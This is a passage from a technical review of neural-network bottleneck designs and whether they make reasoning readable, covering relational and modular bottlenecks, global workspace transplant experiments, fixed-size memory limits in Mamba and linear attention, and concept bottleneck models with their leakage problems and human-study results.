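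Learned comparisons also limit how much a person can read from the matrix, because a high score shows that the network treats two items as alike, but not in what respect. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) reports that a network with a relational bottleneck learned to represent the features relevant to its task separately. In one of Altabaa and Lafferty's language models, a relation linked the word "model" to "state", "machine" and "mathematical". These findings are somewhat encouraging, but they do not show that people could follow a model's reasoning.

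### Learning relations without the restriction

Large pretrained networks can learn the same judgements without such a design. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that vision transformers pretrained with CLIP and then trained further on the task could reach nearly 100 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024), two pretrained vision transformers scored at least 97 per cent on same/different questions and on comparing the relation within one pair to the relation within another.

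Some language models develop a similar mechanism on their own. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found attention heads in Llama3-70B that turn words into abstract variables based on how the words relate to each other. Later heads predict the next variable in the pattern and convert it back into a word.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B patterns. Webb had earlier helped develop the ESBN and the Abstractor. The two researchers swapped a network's internal representation of one pattern for that of the other, and counted how often its answer changed to match. The answer almost never did so in transformers trained on 200 examples, but always did in those trained on 100,000 or more. A larger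 vocabulary had a similar effect. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for relations made little difference, and even plain feedforward networks developed the mechanism. Li and Webb conclude that varied data matters more than architecture.

That result weakens the case for building the restriction into models trained on vast amounts of text. It is still compatible with the ESBN's success, because the ESBN learned its rules from 4 to 8,640 problems with at most five characters. The restriction seems to substitute for varied training data, as Goyal and Bengio would expect of an inductive bias.

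## Whether the bottleneck causes the better generalisation

A network with a bottleneck usually differs in other ways from the networks it is compared with. Goyal and colleagues' workspace also gave the network a memory that lasted from layer to layer, and the ESBN rescaled its inputs. Before crediting the bottleneck with a gain, researchers need to know whether the trained network uses it and whether an ordinary network could have got the same result by other means.

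### Modules that have to find their own jobs

Modular designs rely on each module learning a different job. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested whether this happens, using synthetic data whose structure they knew. In their simplest task, a network receives two numbers and a label *c* for one of several rules, and each rule combines the numbers differently:

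*y* = *α*_c *x*₁ + *β*_c *x*₂

Rule 1 might be 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and rule 2 might be *x*₁ − 3*x*₂. The natural way to divide the work is to use one module per rule. Mittal and colleagues compared four systems, each with more of this structure built in than the one before.

| System | What decides which module answers |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, because one large network does everything |
| Modular | Each module's confidence, based on the numbers and the label |
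| Modular-op | A gate that receives only the label |
| GT-Modular | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

They trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with between 2 and 32 rules, including versions for attention and for sequences. They then tested the networks on familiar kinds of input and on inputs that were more spread out or, for some tasks, of a different length.

The system with the assigned modules usually performed best, and its lead was largest when there were many rules. The modular networks that learned the division themselves usually beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic networks did about as well and sometimes better.

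One reason is that modules often went to waste. In one example, a module never switched on while another handled two rules. Mittal and colleagues call this collapse, and measure the worst case with

*C* = 1 − *R* × min *p*(*m*)

where *R* is the number of rules and *p*(*m*) is how often module *m* is active. With four rules and four modules, *C* is 0 if each is active a quarter of the time. It rises to 0.8 if the least used module is active 5 per cent of the time. Collapse grew worse with more rules, which is when a good division would have helped most. Even the networks whose gate received only the label failed to specialise properly.

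These results may understate the benefit of modules when data are scarce, because the networks got new examples at every training step. The modules also never sent each other messages, since the system only added up their weighted outputs. The experiments show that training often fails to find a good division of labour, but they don't test a narrow channel between modules.

The choice of comparison model matters too. *THEIA* (2026) describes a modular network for three-valued logic and tests it on chains of reasoning longer than those in training. A tuned transformer that replaced the modules, with the same training schedule and the same conversion of results into discrete values, also handled the longer chains. A different transformer could not learn at the learning rate the networks shared and never did better than guessing from answer frequencies, so a comparison with it alone would have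 made the modules look essential.

### A test with three possible answers

Suppose a network has two modules. The source has a list of who holds each object, and the receiver has a list of where each person is. The network correctly answers "Where is the football?", but fails when researchers cut the channel between the modules. The channel clearly matters, for one of two possible reasons. In recombination, the kind of cooperation that global workspace theory describes, the source sends the name of the person with the football, and the receiver looks up that person in its own list. In relay, the source has somehow already worked out the location, and the receiver only repeats it.

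Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu designed a way to tell these apart in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. They run the network on one text, the recipient, and replace the source's message with its message from another text, the donor. In the recipient text, the football is with Jeff, who is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital. The donor text instead puts Bill in the kitchen with the football. The network's answer then shows what the receiver did with the message:

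| What the receiver does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the transplanted message | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own list | Hospital |

A more common transplant test would use a donor text that differs only in who has the football. Bill would then be in the hospital in both texts, so relay and recombination would give the same answer. To check their version of the test, He and Wu built two small networks that could only relay and two that could only recombine. It identified the right process in all 4,096 cases.

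They then applied it to AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters that answers questions about small worlds with four objects, four people and four places. One of its four modules reads only facts about who holds what, and another reads only facts about where people are. The other two read no facts and only compete for the workspace.

AFGW goes through four rounds for each token of its answer. In each round, the modules that can read facts look something up, every module writes a packet of 640 numbers, and learned weights mix the packets into one message. All the modules receive that message before the next round. The part that produces words cannot read the workspace, so a message can affect the answer only if a receiving module uses it. Training rewarded correct answers and gave no guidance on what the modules should send.

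Four models trained this way correctly answered 98 per cent of the questions that needed both lists, in worlds they had not seen in training. Turning the workspace off lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that needed only one list, such as where Jeff is. After the transplant, the models gave the recombined answer in 97 per cent of cases and the donor's answer in 1 per cent. Without the transplant, they gave the recombined answer in 0.4 per cent of cases.

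When He and Wu left the transplanted message in place but restored the receiver's original query, the vector it uses to search its list, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they inserted the new query without the new message, the output matched that of the full transplant, again in 2,047 cases. The message therefore worked by changing whose location the receiver looked up. In a variant with three receivers, which held facts about places, colours and access rights, one transplanted message led all three to their own recombined answers in 84 per cent of cases.

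This is strong evidence that these models use the workspace as intended, but much weaker evidence for making it narrow. Naming one of four people takes 2 bits, but a packet has 640 numbers, more than three times as many as a module's private state. The workspace matters in AFGW because it is the only route between modules, and a much wider workspace could also be the only route. The models generalised to worlds with twice as many people, objects and places, where they answered 95 per cent of the two-list questions correctly without further training. He and Wu did not compare this with a network that had no workspace, so the result cannot show that the workspace was responsible.

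### The same channel, used differently

Another pair of models had a workspace but made almost no use of it. In each model, four modules competed for access to the workspace, which sent a message to all of them. The models were given short stories in which people moved around and picked things up, and both correctly answered every held-out question, including those that required two steps. None of 2,048 outputs changed when He and Wu blanked the message, or when they replaced it with one from a donor run.

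These models differed from AFGW in two ways. A single module could read all the facts, so it could find who had an object and then where that person was on its own. The part of the model that produced the answer could also read the workspace directly. Blanking the workspace at that point made 405 of 2,048 answers wrong, so the models did use it, but mainly as a place to put output. The models had all the parts of a global workspace and a perfect score, so neither a diagram nor an accuracy test would have shown that they used the workspace this way.

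Training data alone can also determine what crosses the channel. He and Wu trained two models with the same architecture, in which the source could read both lists. They trained one with the relevant entries in the receiver's list replaced by random ones, so only the source could work out the answer, and the other with both lists intact. When tested with intact lists, both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed without the workspace. The usual kind of transplant could not distinguish them, but after the three-answer transplant, the first model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the second gave the recombined answer in all 512.

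Four further models received random entries in only a quarter of the two-step training examples, and they still relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. Relay was probably the safer strategy because it worked on every example, while a receiver that used its own list would sometimes be wrong.

Relay is a disappointing outcome for anyone who hopes to follow a model's reasoning, because the source has already finished the reasoning and only the conclusion passes through the workspace. An observer would learn that the answer was "kitchen" but not that the model had first worked out that Bill had the football. A bottleneck restricts the routes that information can take, but training still determines what the network sends along them.

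Turning a channel off can also understate how much a network uses it if another route can take over. In two models with a second route between the modules, blanking the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Yet transplanting a message into the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, so the workspace was contributing even though the other route could replace it.

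The test also works on other designs. He and Wu trained two models with a workspace of four slots, in the style of Goyal and colleagues. Transplanting the source's messages from three rounds gave the recombined answer in 432 of 512 cases for one model and 416 of 512 for the other, so those models used their workspaces too. They tried a similar test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained transformer, by altering its representation of a name it had to look up later. Recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128.

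### Generalisation through training tasks

Researchers can also get a network to generalise by changing its training tasks. People who learn the verb "skip" can immediately understand "skip twice" or "skip around a cone", because they can combine a new word with what they already know. This ability, called systematic generalisation, is close to what Goyal and Bengio hoped to get from modules and sparse rules. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, got it from a standard transformer with about 1.4 million parameters.

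The network trained on 100,000 small lessons, each in a new invented language. In one language, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle, and "fep" repeating the previous circle three times. The network saw up to 14 worked examples and then had to interpret new phrases, such as "wif fep". Memorising the meanings didn't help because they changed from lesson to lesson, so the network had to learn how to work out what words meant and combine them.

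Lake and Baroni gave a similar test to 25 people, who answered 80.7 per cent of the new phrases correctly. The network averaged 82.4 per cent when it sampled its answers. This close match is less surprising because the training deliberately included human-like mistakes at about the rate people made them. The best version of the network got everything right when it always chose its most likely answer, which is better evidence of what the network could do.

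They also tried a simpler version of this training on two existing benchmarks. In SCAN, a network has to turn instructions into actions, and in COGS it has to turn sentences into logical formulas. Both rows below show error rates for networks built from standard transformer components, although the one that practised on changing meanings processed its worked examples separately.

| Training | New verb "jump" (SCAN) | "Around right" (SCAN) | "Opposite right" (SCAN) | New words and uses (COGS) |
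|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.27% | 51.13% | 100.00% | 6.08% |
| Practice with changing meanings | 0.22% | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.87% |

In the first test, ordinary training taught the network what "jump" meant but left it almost unable to use the word in longer instructions. Swapping word meanings during training nearly eliminated the problem.

The network still got every answer wrong on instructions that required longer outputs than those in training, and on three kinds of more complex sentence. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when training covers the kind of generalisation that the test requires. The method still needs an inductive bias, which here came from the researchers' choice of training tasks. This fits Li and Webb's finding that varied data mattered more than architecture for learning abstract patterns. An architecture with the right bias might still be useful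 where nobody knows which training tasks to choose.

### General-purpose models at scale

In 2020, Goyal and Bengio started from the observation that people cope with new situations much better than machines do. In 2023, Lake and Baroni reported preliminary experiments suggesting that systematic generalisation was still a challenge, or at least an open question, for large language models such as GPT-4.

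The gap looks very different at the end of 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, after working on it with Claude, the company's general-purpose model (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

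Claude could not have memorised a proof that nobody had found, so it had to combine ideas in a way that went beyond its training examples. Anthropic had not designed it around a global workspace, which makes it hard to argue that advanced generalisation requires a hand-built bottleneck.

The proof is weaker evidence on whether a bottleneck would help. Alpöge guided the approach, and mathematics is a field where a computer can check the result. Goyal and Bengio were also interested in how few examples a learner needs, and a model trained on a large share of the world's text is a poor test of that. Such models may also already have bottlenecks, because they reason at length in writing, and researchers have found a workspace-like structure, the J-space, inside Claude. A fair test would train two large models on the same data with the same computing power, and give only one a designed bottleneck.

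### The cost of a fixed-size memory

Some widely used models, including Mamba and those with linear attention, already have a bottleneck in their memory. They compress all earlier text into a fixed-size state, whereas an ordinary transformer keeps vectors for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) describes a trade-off in which each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is, but recall is limited. These fixed-size states are often large, so they are bottlenecks only in comparison with long texts, but their limited recall still shows what can go wrong when all of a model's memory has to pass through a limited channel.

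Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for the simplest test of memory, which is to read a random string and repeat it. If the state can take |*S*| different values, the string has *L* symbols, and each symbol comes from an alphabet of *D*, then

*P*(perfect copy) < |*S*| / *D*ᴸ

The model has to reproduce the string from its state alone, so it can't produce more different strings than its state has possible values. A 100-bit state has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values. Thirty random letters carry about 141 bits, so a model with a 100-bit state has less than a one in two trillion chance of copying them all correctly. A transformer can instead look back at the original string, find the last few symbols it wrote, and copy whatever comes next.

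In practice, fixed-size models fail well before they reach this limit. Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. A transformer with a suitable position encoding copied almost perfectly at every length, while the accuracy of Mamba and an LSTM dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length. The models with the bottleneck therefore did worse on this test of out-of-distribution generalisation. Among models already trained on ordinary text, a transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding numbers in a phone book of 70 or more entries.

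Whether the question came before or after the string made a big difference. When it came first, the models with a fixed-size memory handled longer strings perfectly, because they could ignore everything irrelevant. When it came afterwards, they had to have stored the whole string. A small memory works well when a system knows in advance what will matter, but an assistant that reads a long contract before anyone asks about clause 14 doesn't know which parts it will need.

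A small example shows how linear attention loses information. For each item, the model adds a key multiplied by a value to its state:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

It recalls an item by multiplying the state by the item's key. Suppose it stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0, 1). The state is then (5, 10), and the first key correctly returns 5. If the second key is instead (0.6, 0.8), the state is (11, 8) and the first key returns 11 instead of 5. The two items have interfered, and interference becomes harder to avoid as more items share the state.

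*Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) measured how much such states can hold. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, half of them keys and half values, models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. Each value carries 12 bits, so the models recovered only about 0.4 bits per number in the state. The size of the state affected recall much more than the number of parameters did.

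Even so, much of the poor recall in language models came from how they were trained. Lindqvist and Orvieto had a linear-attention model, DeltaNet, predict each next token in the second copy of a repeated 4,096-token passage. It was right about 50 per cent of the time, roughly the same as when it hadn't seen the first copy. After training on copying, it scored 99.8 per cent with a state of the same size. The copying training also cut its accuracy at ordinary prediction from 49.4 to 22.4 per cent.

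A gentler method added repeated sentences to the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefited from distant context. Four kinds of linear-attention model trained this way for the last fifth of training matched a normally trained transformer on one measure of long-distance recall, and their ordinary prediction got only slightly worse. Only 1.7 per cent of tokens in the ordinary text required this kind of recall, which may be why the models had not learned it. As with AFGW, the size of the channel set a limit, and training determined how much of the channel the model used.

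Many developers now combine the two kinds of memory. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes hybrid models in which three-quarters of the layers have a fixed-size state and the rest use full attention, because each head's state can hold only about 128 associations. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested the two memories separately in hybrid versions of Qwen and Falcon. With only the attention memory, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at finding exact items in a text, but that accuracy fell to zero when they had only the fixed-size state.

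The fixed-size state affected which language the model answered in. After reading an instruction to answer only in French, a model left with only its attention memory could report that the requested language was French but still answered in English. When it was left with only the fixed-size state, it greeted the user with "Bonjour!" Removing one memory is unnatural for a model, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the attention memory from one text with the fixed-size state from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first text in the language requested by the second.

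Reading the attention memory would therefore show which language the user had asked for, but not which language the model was going to use. The full-attention layers also let information bypass the fixed-size state, and hybrid models depend on this for exact recall. Removing this bypass to make the model easier to follow would mean worse recall or a much larger state.

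## Bottlenecks made of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, designers decide in advance what each variable in the channel means. They give it a name, such as "wing is black", and train the network to set it accordingly. Workspaces and relational bottlenecks also restrict what a network can pass on, but the meaning of their contents emerges in training. Of all these designs, the concept bottleneck is the most direct attempt to make reasoning readable in human concepts.

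### How the design works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the standard form. One part of the network, *g*, turns an input *x* into a list of concept scores, and a second part, *f*, computes the output from those scores:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

For a photograph of a bird, *ĉ* might contain 0.9 for "wing is black" and 0.1 for "beak is curved", and *f* predicts the species, *ŷ*, from *ĉ* alone. Similar designs for recognising faces and animals date from 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate.

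Training needs examples that people have labelled with both the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three methods:

- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concept labels and separately teaches *f* to predict the answer from the true labels. *f* meets the imperfect scores from *g* only when the network is in use.
- Sequential training teaches *g* first and then trains *f* on its scores, so *f* can adapt to the mistakes *g* makes.
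- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the error in the answer plus *λ* times the error in the concepts. A small *λ* lets *g* distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

They tested the methods on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts. In another test, they pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training and then swapped the backgrounds for testing. For example, robins might appear against sky in training and against grass in testing.

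| Network | Error in arthritis grade (0–3) | Wrong species | Wrong species, backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Standard, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The last column supports the hope that these models generalise better out of distribution. Koh and colleagues explain that many species share each concept, so the network is trained on "black wing" against many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on any of them. But the standard network had a layer just as narrow as the others, and removing that layer barely changed its results on ordinary photographs. The improvement therefore probably came from the concept labels rather than the narrowness.

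Concept labels can also replace some of the training data. On the x-rays, a sequential network with a quarter of the data matched the standard one. Koh and colleagues give a formula for a simple case in which the concepts and the answer are both noisy linear functions of the input. With *k* concepts, *d* input numbers and plenty of data, the avoidable error of an independently trained network, divided by that of a standard one, is at most

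((*k*/*d*) *σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C) / (*σ*²_Y + *σ*²_C)

where *σ*²_Y and *σ*²_C measure the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input numbers, and concept labels with a tenth of the noise of the answers, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the concept labels are as noisy as the answers, the limit rises to about 0.5.

A person can also correct a concept while the network is in use. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that score and *f* will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted scores with the true labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independently trained networks gained the most from full correction, probably because *f* had learned from true labels. One joint network with a very small *λ* got slightly worse when given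 the correct concepts, which suggests that its scores encoded something other than the named concepts.

### Leakage

Suppose that two bird species both have black wings, and that the score for "wing is black" is 0.71 for species A and 0.74 for species B. A person would read both scores as "probably black". The output layer can learn to compute

200 × (score − 0.725)

which gives −3 for A and +3 for B. A standard conversion to probabilities turns these into a 5 per cent and a 95 per cent chance of species B. The network identifies the species almost perfectly from a concept that does not distinguish them. If someone then corrects the score to 1, because the wing really is black, the result is 55 and the network becomes certain that every such bird is B.

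This is leakage, the same problem as the price whose decimals hid a code. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as

*I*(*Ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) > *I*(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)

where *I* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, *C*ᵢ is the true concept, *Ĉ*ᵢ is its score and *Y* is the answer. In the example, the true concept reveals nothing about which of the two species it is, while the score reveals almost a full bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

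Joint training directly rewards leakage, because any difference between 0.71 and 0.74 that helps *f* reduces the total error. According to *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), Margeloiu and colleagues reported leakage in 2021, and Mahinpei and colleagues then found it in sequentially trained networks too. The sequential result is more surprising because *g* never trains on the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it with only two active concepts.

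For example, suppose a network scores handwritten digits only on "is a 4" and "is a 5", and *f* must predict from those scores whether a digit is odd. Both concepts are false for a 9 and for a 2, so the true labels would not distinguish them. But a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 2 does, so its score for "is a 4" will probably be slightly higher. *f* can learn to use this difference even if the scores were never trained to encode whether a digit is odd.

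### Repairs and their costs

The simplest repair is to round every score to 0 or 1, which makes the concepts "hard". Scores of 0.71 and 0.74 both become 1, so the difference between them is lost. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes this as preventing leakage but making predictions worse. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) found that rounding substantially reduced the accuracy of a plain concept bottleneck on the bird photographs.

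Rounding may not stop leakage completely. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that a weaker form remains with yes/no concepts. A hard score carries at most one bit, but that bit can be false. If a network sets eight concepts wrongly in a consistent pattern, their 256 combinations are enough to give each of the 200 species its own code.

Marton Havasi, Sonali Parbhoo and Finale Doshi-Velez proposed a related method in 2022 that treats each score as a probability, draws yes/no values at random many times, and averages the resulting answers. With scores of 0.71 and 0.74, the draws are "yes" 71 and 74 per cent of the time. The average probability of species B can then differ by at most 3 percentage points between the two birds, compared with 90 points for the output layer above.

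Other designers accept that a list of concepts will be incomplete and add a side channel, which takes information from the input straight to the output. In the 2024 experiments with hybrid models, which have a side channel, rounding the concepts hardly changed accuracy. But Koh and colleagues had warned that a side channel prevents clean corrections, because after someone changes the score for "wing is black", the network may still be using that concept through the side channel. According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), some designs train the side channel to exclude anything the named concepts already cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage* counts a side channel as a form of leakage, but notes that forcing everything through the concepts can reduce accuracy a lot.

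A bottleneck can also represent each concept by a vector, called a concept embedding, instead of a single number. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that this tends to increase leakage, since a vector has more room for extra information. In one training run of each design, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task at 0.052 for a plain concept bottleneck and 0.098 for concept embeddings. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. Testing for leakage therefore also requires testing whether the model bypasses its concepts.

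### Tests with meaningless concepts

If a network does just as well with meaningless concepts, its accuracy with real ones is no evidence that it uses them as named. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels reveal nothing about the image or the answer, and then retraining the network. A second test replaces a trained network's concept scores with the true values to see whether accuracy falls. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but a "label-free" concept bottleneck leaked strongly because its output layer predicted the answer from small differences between scores.

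Label-free designs avoid the cost of human labelling by having a language model write the list of concepts. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) used GPT-3 to produce 4,523 concepts for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Another request to GPT-3 produced 4,380. Networks built from the two lists were almost equally accurate, at 71.95 and 71.89 per cent respectively, but their explanations for the same image could differ considerably, even when they gave the same answer.

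A concept bottleneck can be nearly as accurate with random concepts as with learned ones. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined networks that add a concept layer to an existing image model, and replaced the learned concept directions with random ones. With the same number of concepts, the learned directions were only marginally more accurate. This is because enough random mixtures of the image model's features preserve the information in them. For example, anyone who knows *a* + 2*b* and 3*a* − *b* can work out both *a* and *b*, though neither mixture has a meaning of its own.

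The way concepts get their labels can also reveal the answer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) tested a labelling system called VLG-CBM by replacing real concept names with nonsense such as "bird pizza". VLG-CBM looks for a concept only in images of the species that concept is assigned to, so "bird pizza" can become a label for one species. The network could still identify birds correctly using just one or two such concepts.

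### Concept bottlenecks in language models

The concepts to use are fairly obvious for images of birds but harder to choose for text, which can be about anything. An early design, the Text Bottleneck Model, had GPT-4 score the concepts in each text and trained a simple classifier on the scores. Sun and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) removed the need for GPT-4 to label every text, which let the method handle classification datasets of more than 500,000 examples. ChatGPT supplied the concepts. For a set of news articles, they included categories such as sport and business, which are also the labels the classifier has to predict.

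Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs, is a much larger attempt. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 8 billion parameters and fills in blank tokens a block at a time instead of writing strictly from left to right. To get its concepts, the researchers had a language model tag passages from 6.6 million documents, grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and had the language model name the groups. Some additional labels for tone and other attributes bring the list to 33,732 named concepts.

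The concept module comes after all the transformer's layers and splits their final vector *h* into three parts:

*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

Here *k̂* is the contribution of the named concepts, and *û* is the contribution of about 101,000 unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual, *ε* = *h* − *k̂* − *û*, is what the other two leave out. The model's preference for each possible next token is a sum over these parts, so a reader can calculate exactly how much each concept added to it.

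However, the three parts always add up to *h*, because the residual carries whatever the other two leave unexplained. With the residual included, the module passes on everything it receives, so it is not a bottleneck in the sense used here. Madsen and colleagues randomly drop residual information during training to discourage the model from relying on it. They also tried removing the residual altogether, but kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

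They report that concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the model's output preferences, measured as

(|*k̂* part| + |*û* part|) / (|*k̂* part| + |*û* part| + |*ε* part|)

This score counts named and unnamed concepts together. It would be 87.5 per cent if the named concepts contributed 1, the unnamed concepts 6 and the remaining part 1, and it would be the same if the named concepts contributed 6 and the unnamed concepts 1. The score also covers only the last step. The concept module has about 4 per cent of the parameters, and the layers that produce *h* are as hard to read as in any other transformer. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

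The performance loss from the concept module is hard to isolate at full size. In smaller experiments, Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module over a thousandfold range of computing power. They found a small, fixed shift in how performance scaled, with no penalty that grew with computing power. They compared the 8-billion-parameter model only with other developers' models. It averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks, against 48.2 for LLaMA2 7B, 60.0 for LLaMA3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. After further training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6 on a different set, where LLaMA3 scored 55.4. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone.

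Madsen and colleagues also checked the names with people. Nine annotators saw lists of words typical of passages tagged with a concept, and found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of cases. In a blind comparison, annotators rated the fit of machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and human-written names at 3.50. Because the word lists came from the training text, this shows that the names suit the passages, but not that they match the model's internal variables. A language model assessed that match by rating how well the tokens that each concept makes more likely fitted its name, and gave an average of 3.77 out of 5.

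Changing a concept does not always have the intended effect. When researchers added concepts to Steerling's internal vectors after its main training, the model did not respond to about a third of those tested, at any strength. Extra training on such changes raised the presence of the chosen concept in the text from 1.07 to 1.25 and the quality of the writing from 0.97 to 1.06, both on a scale from 0 to 2. On the earlier version, asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality, so it produced less of the concept but much better text.

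### Whether people benefit

Most tests of correction still simulate the person making it. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck. Adding one concept typical of the correct class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the system most often got wrong, but choosing that concept requires knowing the answer. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), strengthening the concepts present in an image worked much better than a control edit, which is some evidence that the concepts matter. One of its examples fixes a wrong answer of "barbershop" by switching off the concept "a sign that says barbershop". A person could easily make that correction, but only because the concept practically contains the answer.

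Real people gain less from changing concept scores. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with expertise in dermatology a model that correctly diagnosed 70 per cent of ten skin images. Seven of them made 93 changes to concept scores, of which only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who made changes were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for those who made none.

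Furby and colleagues also had 104 people play blackjack with advice from a model. Seeing the concepts improved their play compared with seeing only the advice. Changing the concepts made players agree with the model more often but did not significantly improve their decisions. In both studies, people's changes mostly made the concept scores more accurate without reliably improving the model's answers, perhaps because the model weighted the concepts differently than people did.

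The largest study is more encouraging. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 705 people either to spot fraudulent emails or to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts and was right on 80 per cent of the items people saw.

| What people saw | Correct on emails | Correct on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
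| No model | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts they could change | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from seeing the model's answer. Adding concepts made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either task. On the emails, concepts did help people when the model was wrong. Those who saw them were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who saw only the answer.

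People were much more likely to change a wrong concept than a right one, but they still left about two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts alone, and roughly a third of participants never changed anything. Those who changed sparrow concepts were right 86 per cent of the time, significantly more than people who saw only the answer. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because leaving out participants who changed nothing made no difference in the email task. They suggest that concepts help most when a task feels difficult and the concepts are easy to see, as with a striped chest, and less when they are matters of judgement, as with the tone of an email.

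These studies measure whether people make better decisions, which is only indirect evidence that they understand the model. Evidence on whether concepts help people predict a model's answers is mixed. Bogani and colleagues cite studies in which they did, while Furby and colleagues cite others in which concept explanations performed poorly. Furby and colleagues also cite a finding that people prefer to see no more than 32 concepts. Steerling uses up to 32 named concepts for each token, but it also uses up to 128 unnamed ones. A 200-token answer could therefore involve 32,000 concept scores, including 25,600 for unnamed concepts.

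## Sparse connections and discrete codes inside language models

Steerling's concept module comes after the transformer's last layer. Two other designs put a constraint inside the layers and let training determine what each part represents. One removes most of the connections, and the other replaces internal vectors with entries from a learned list.

Besides attention, each transformer layer has a block of neurons, each of which computes one number from a token's vector. In an ordinary "dense" model, a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Sparse connections and discrete codes are both meant to address this problem. A common explanation for it is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and reusing each neuron for several features.

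### Training with few connections

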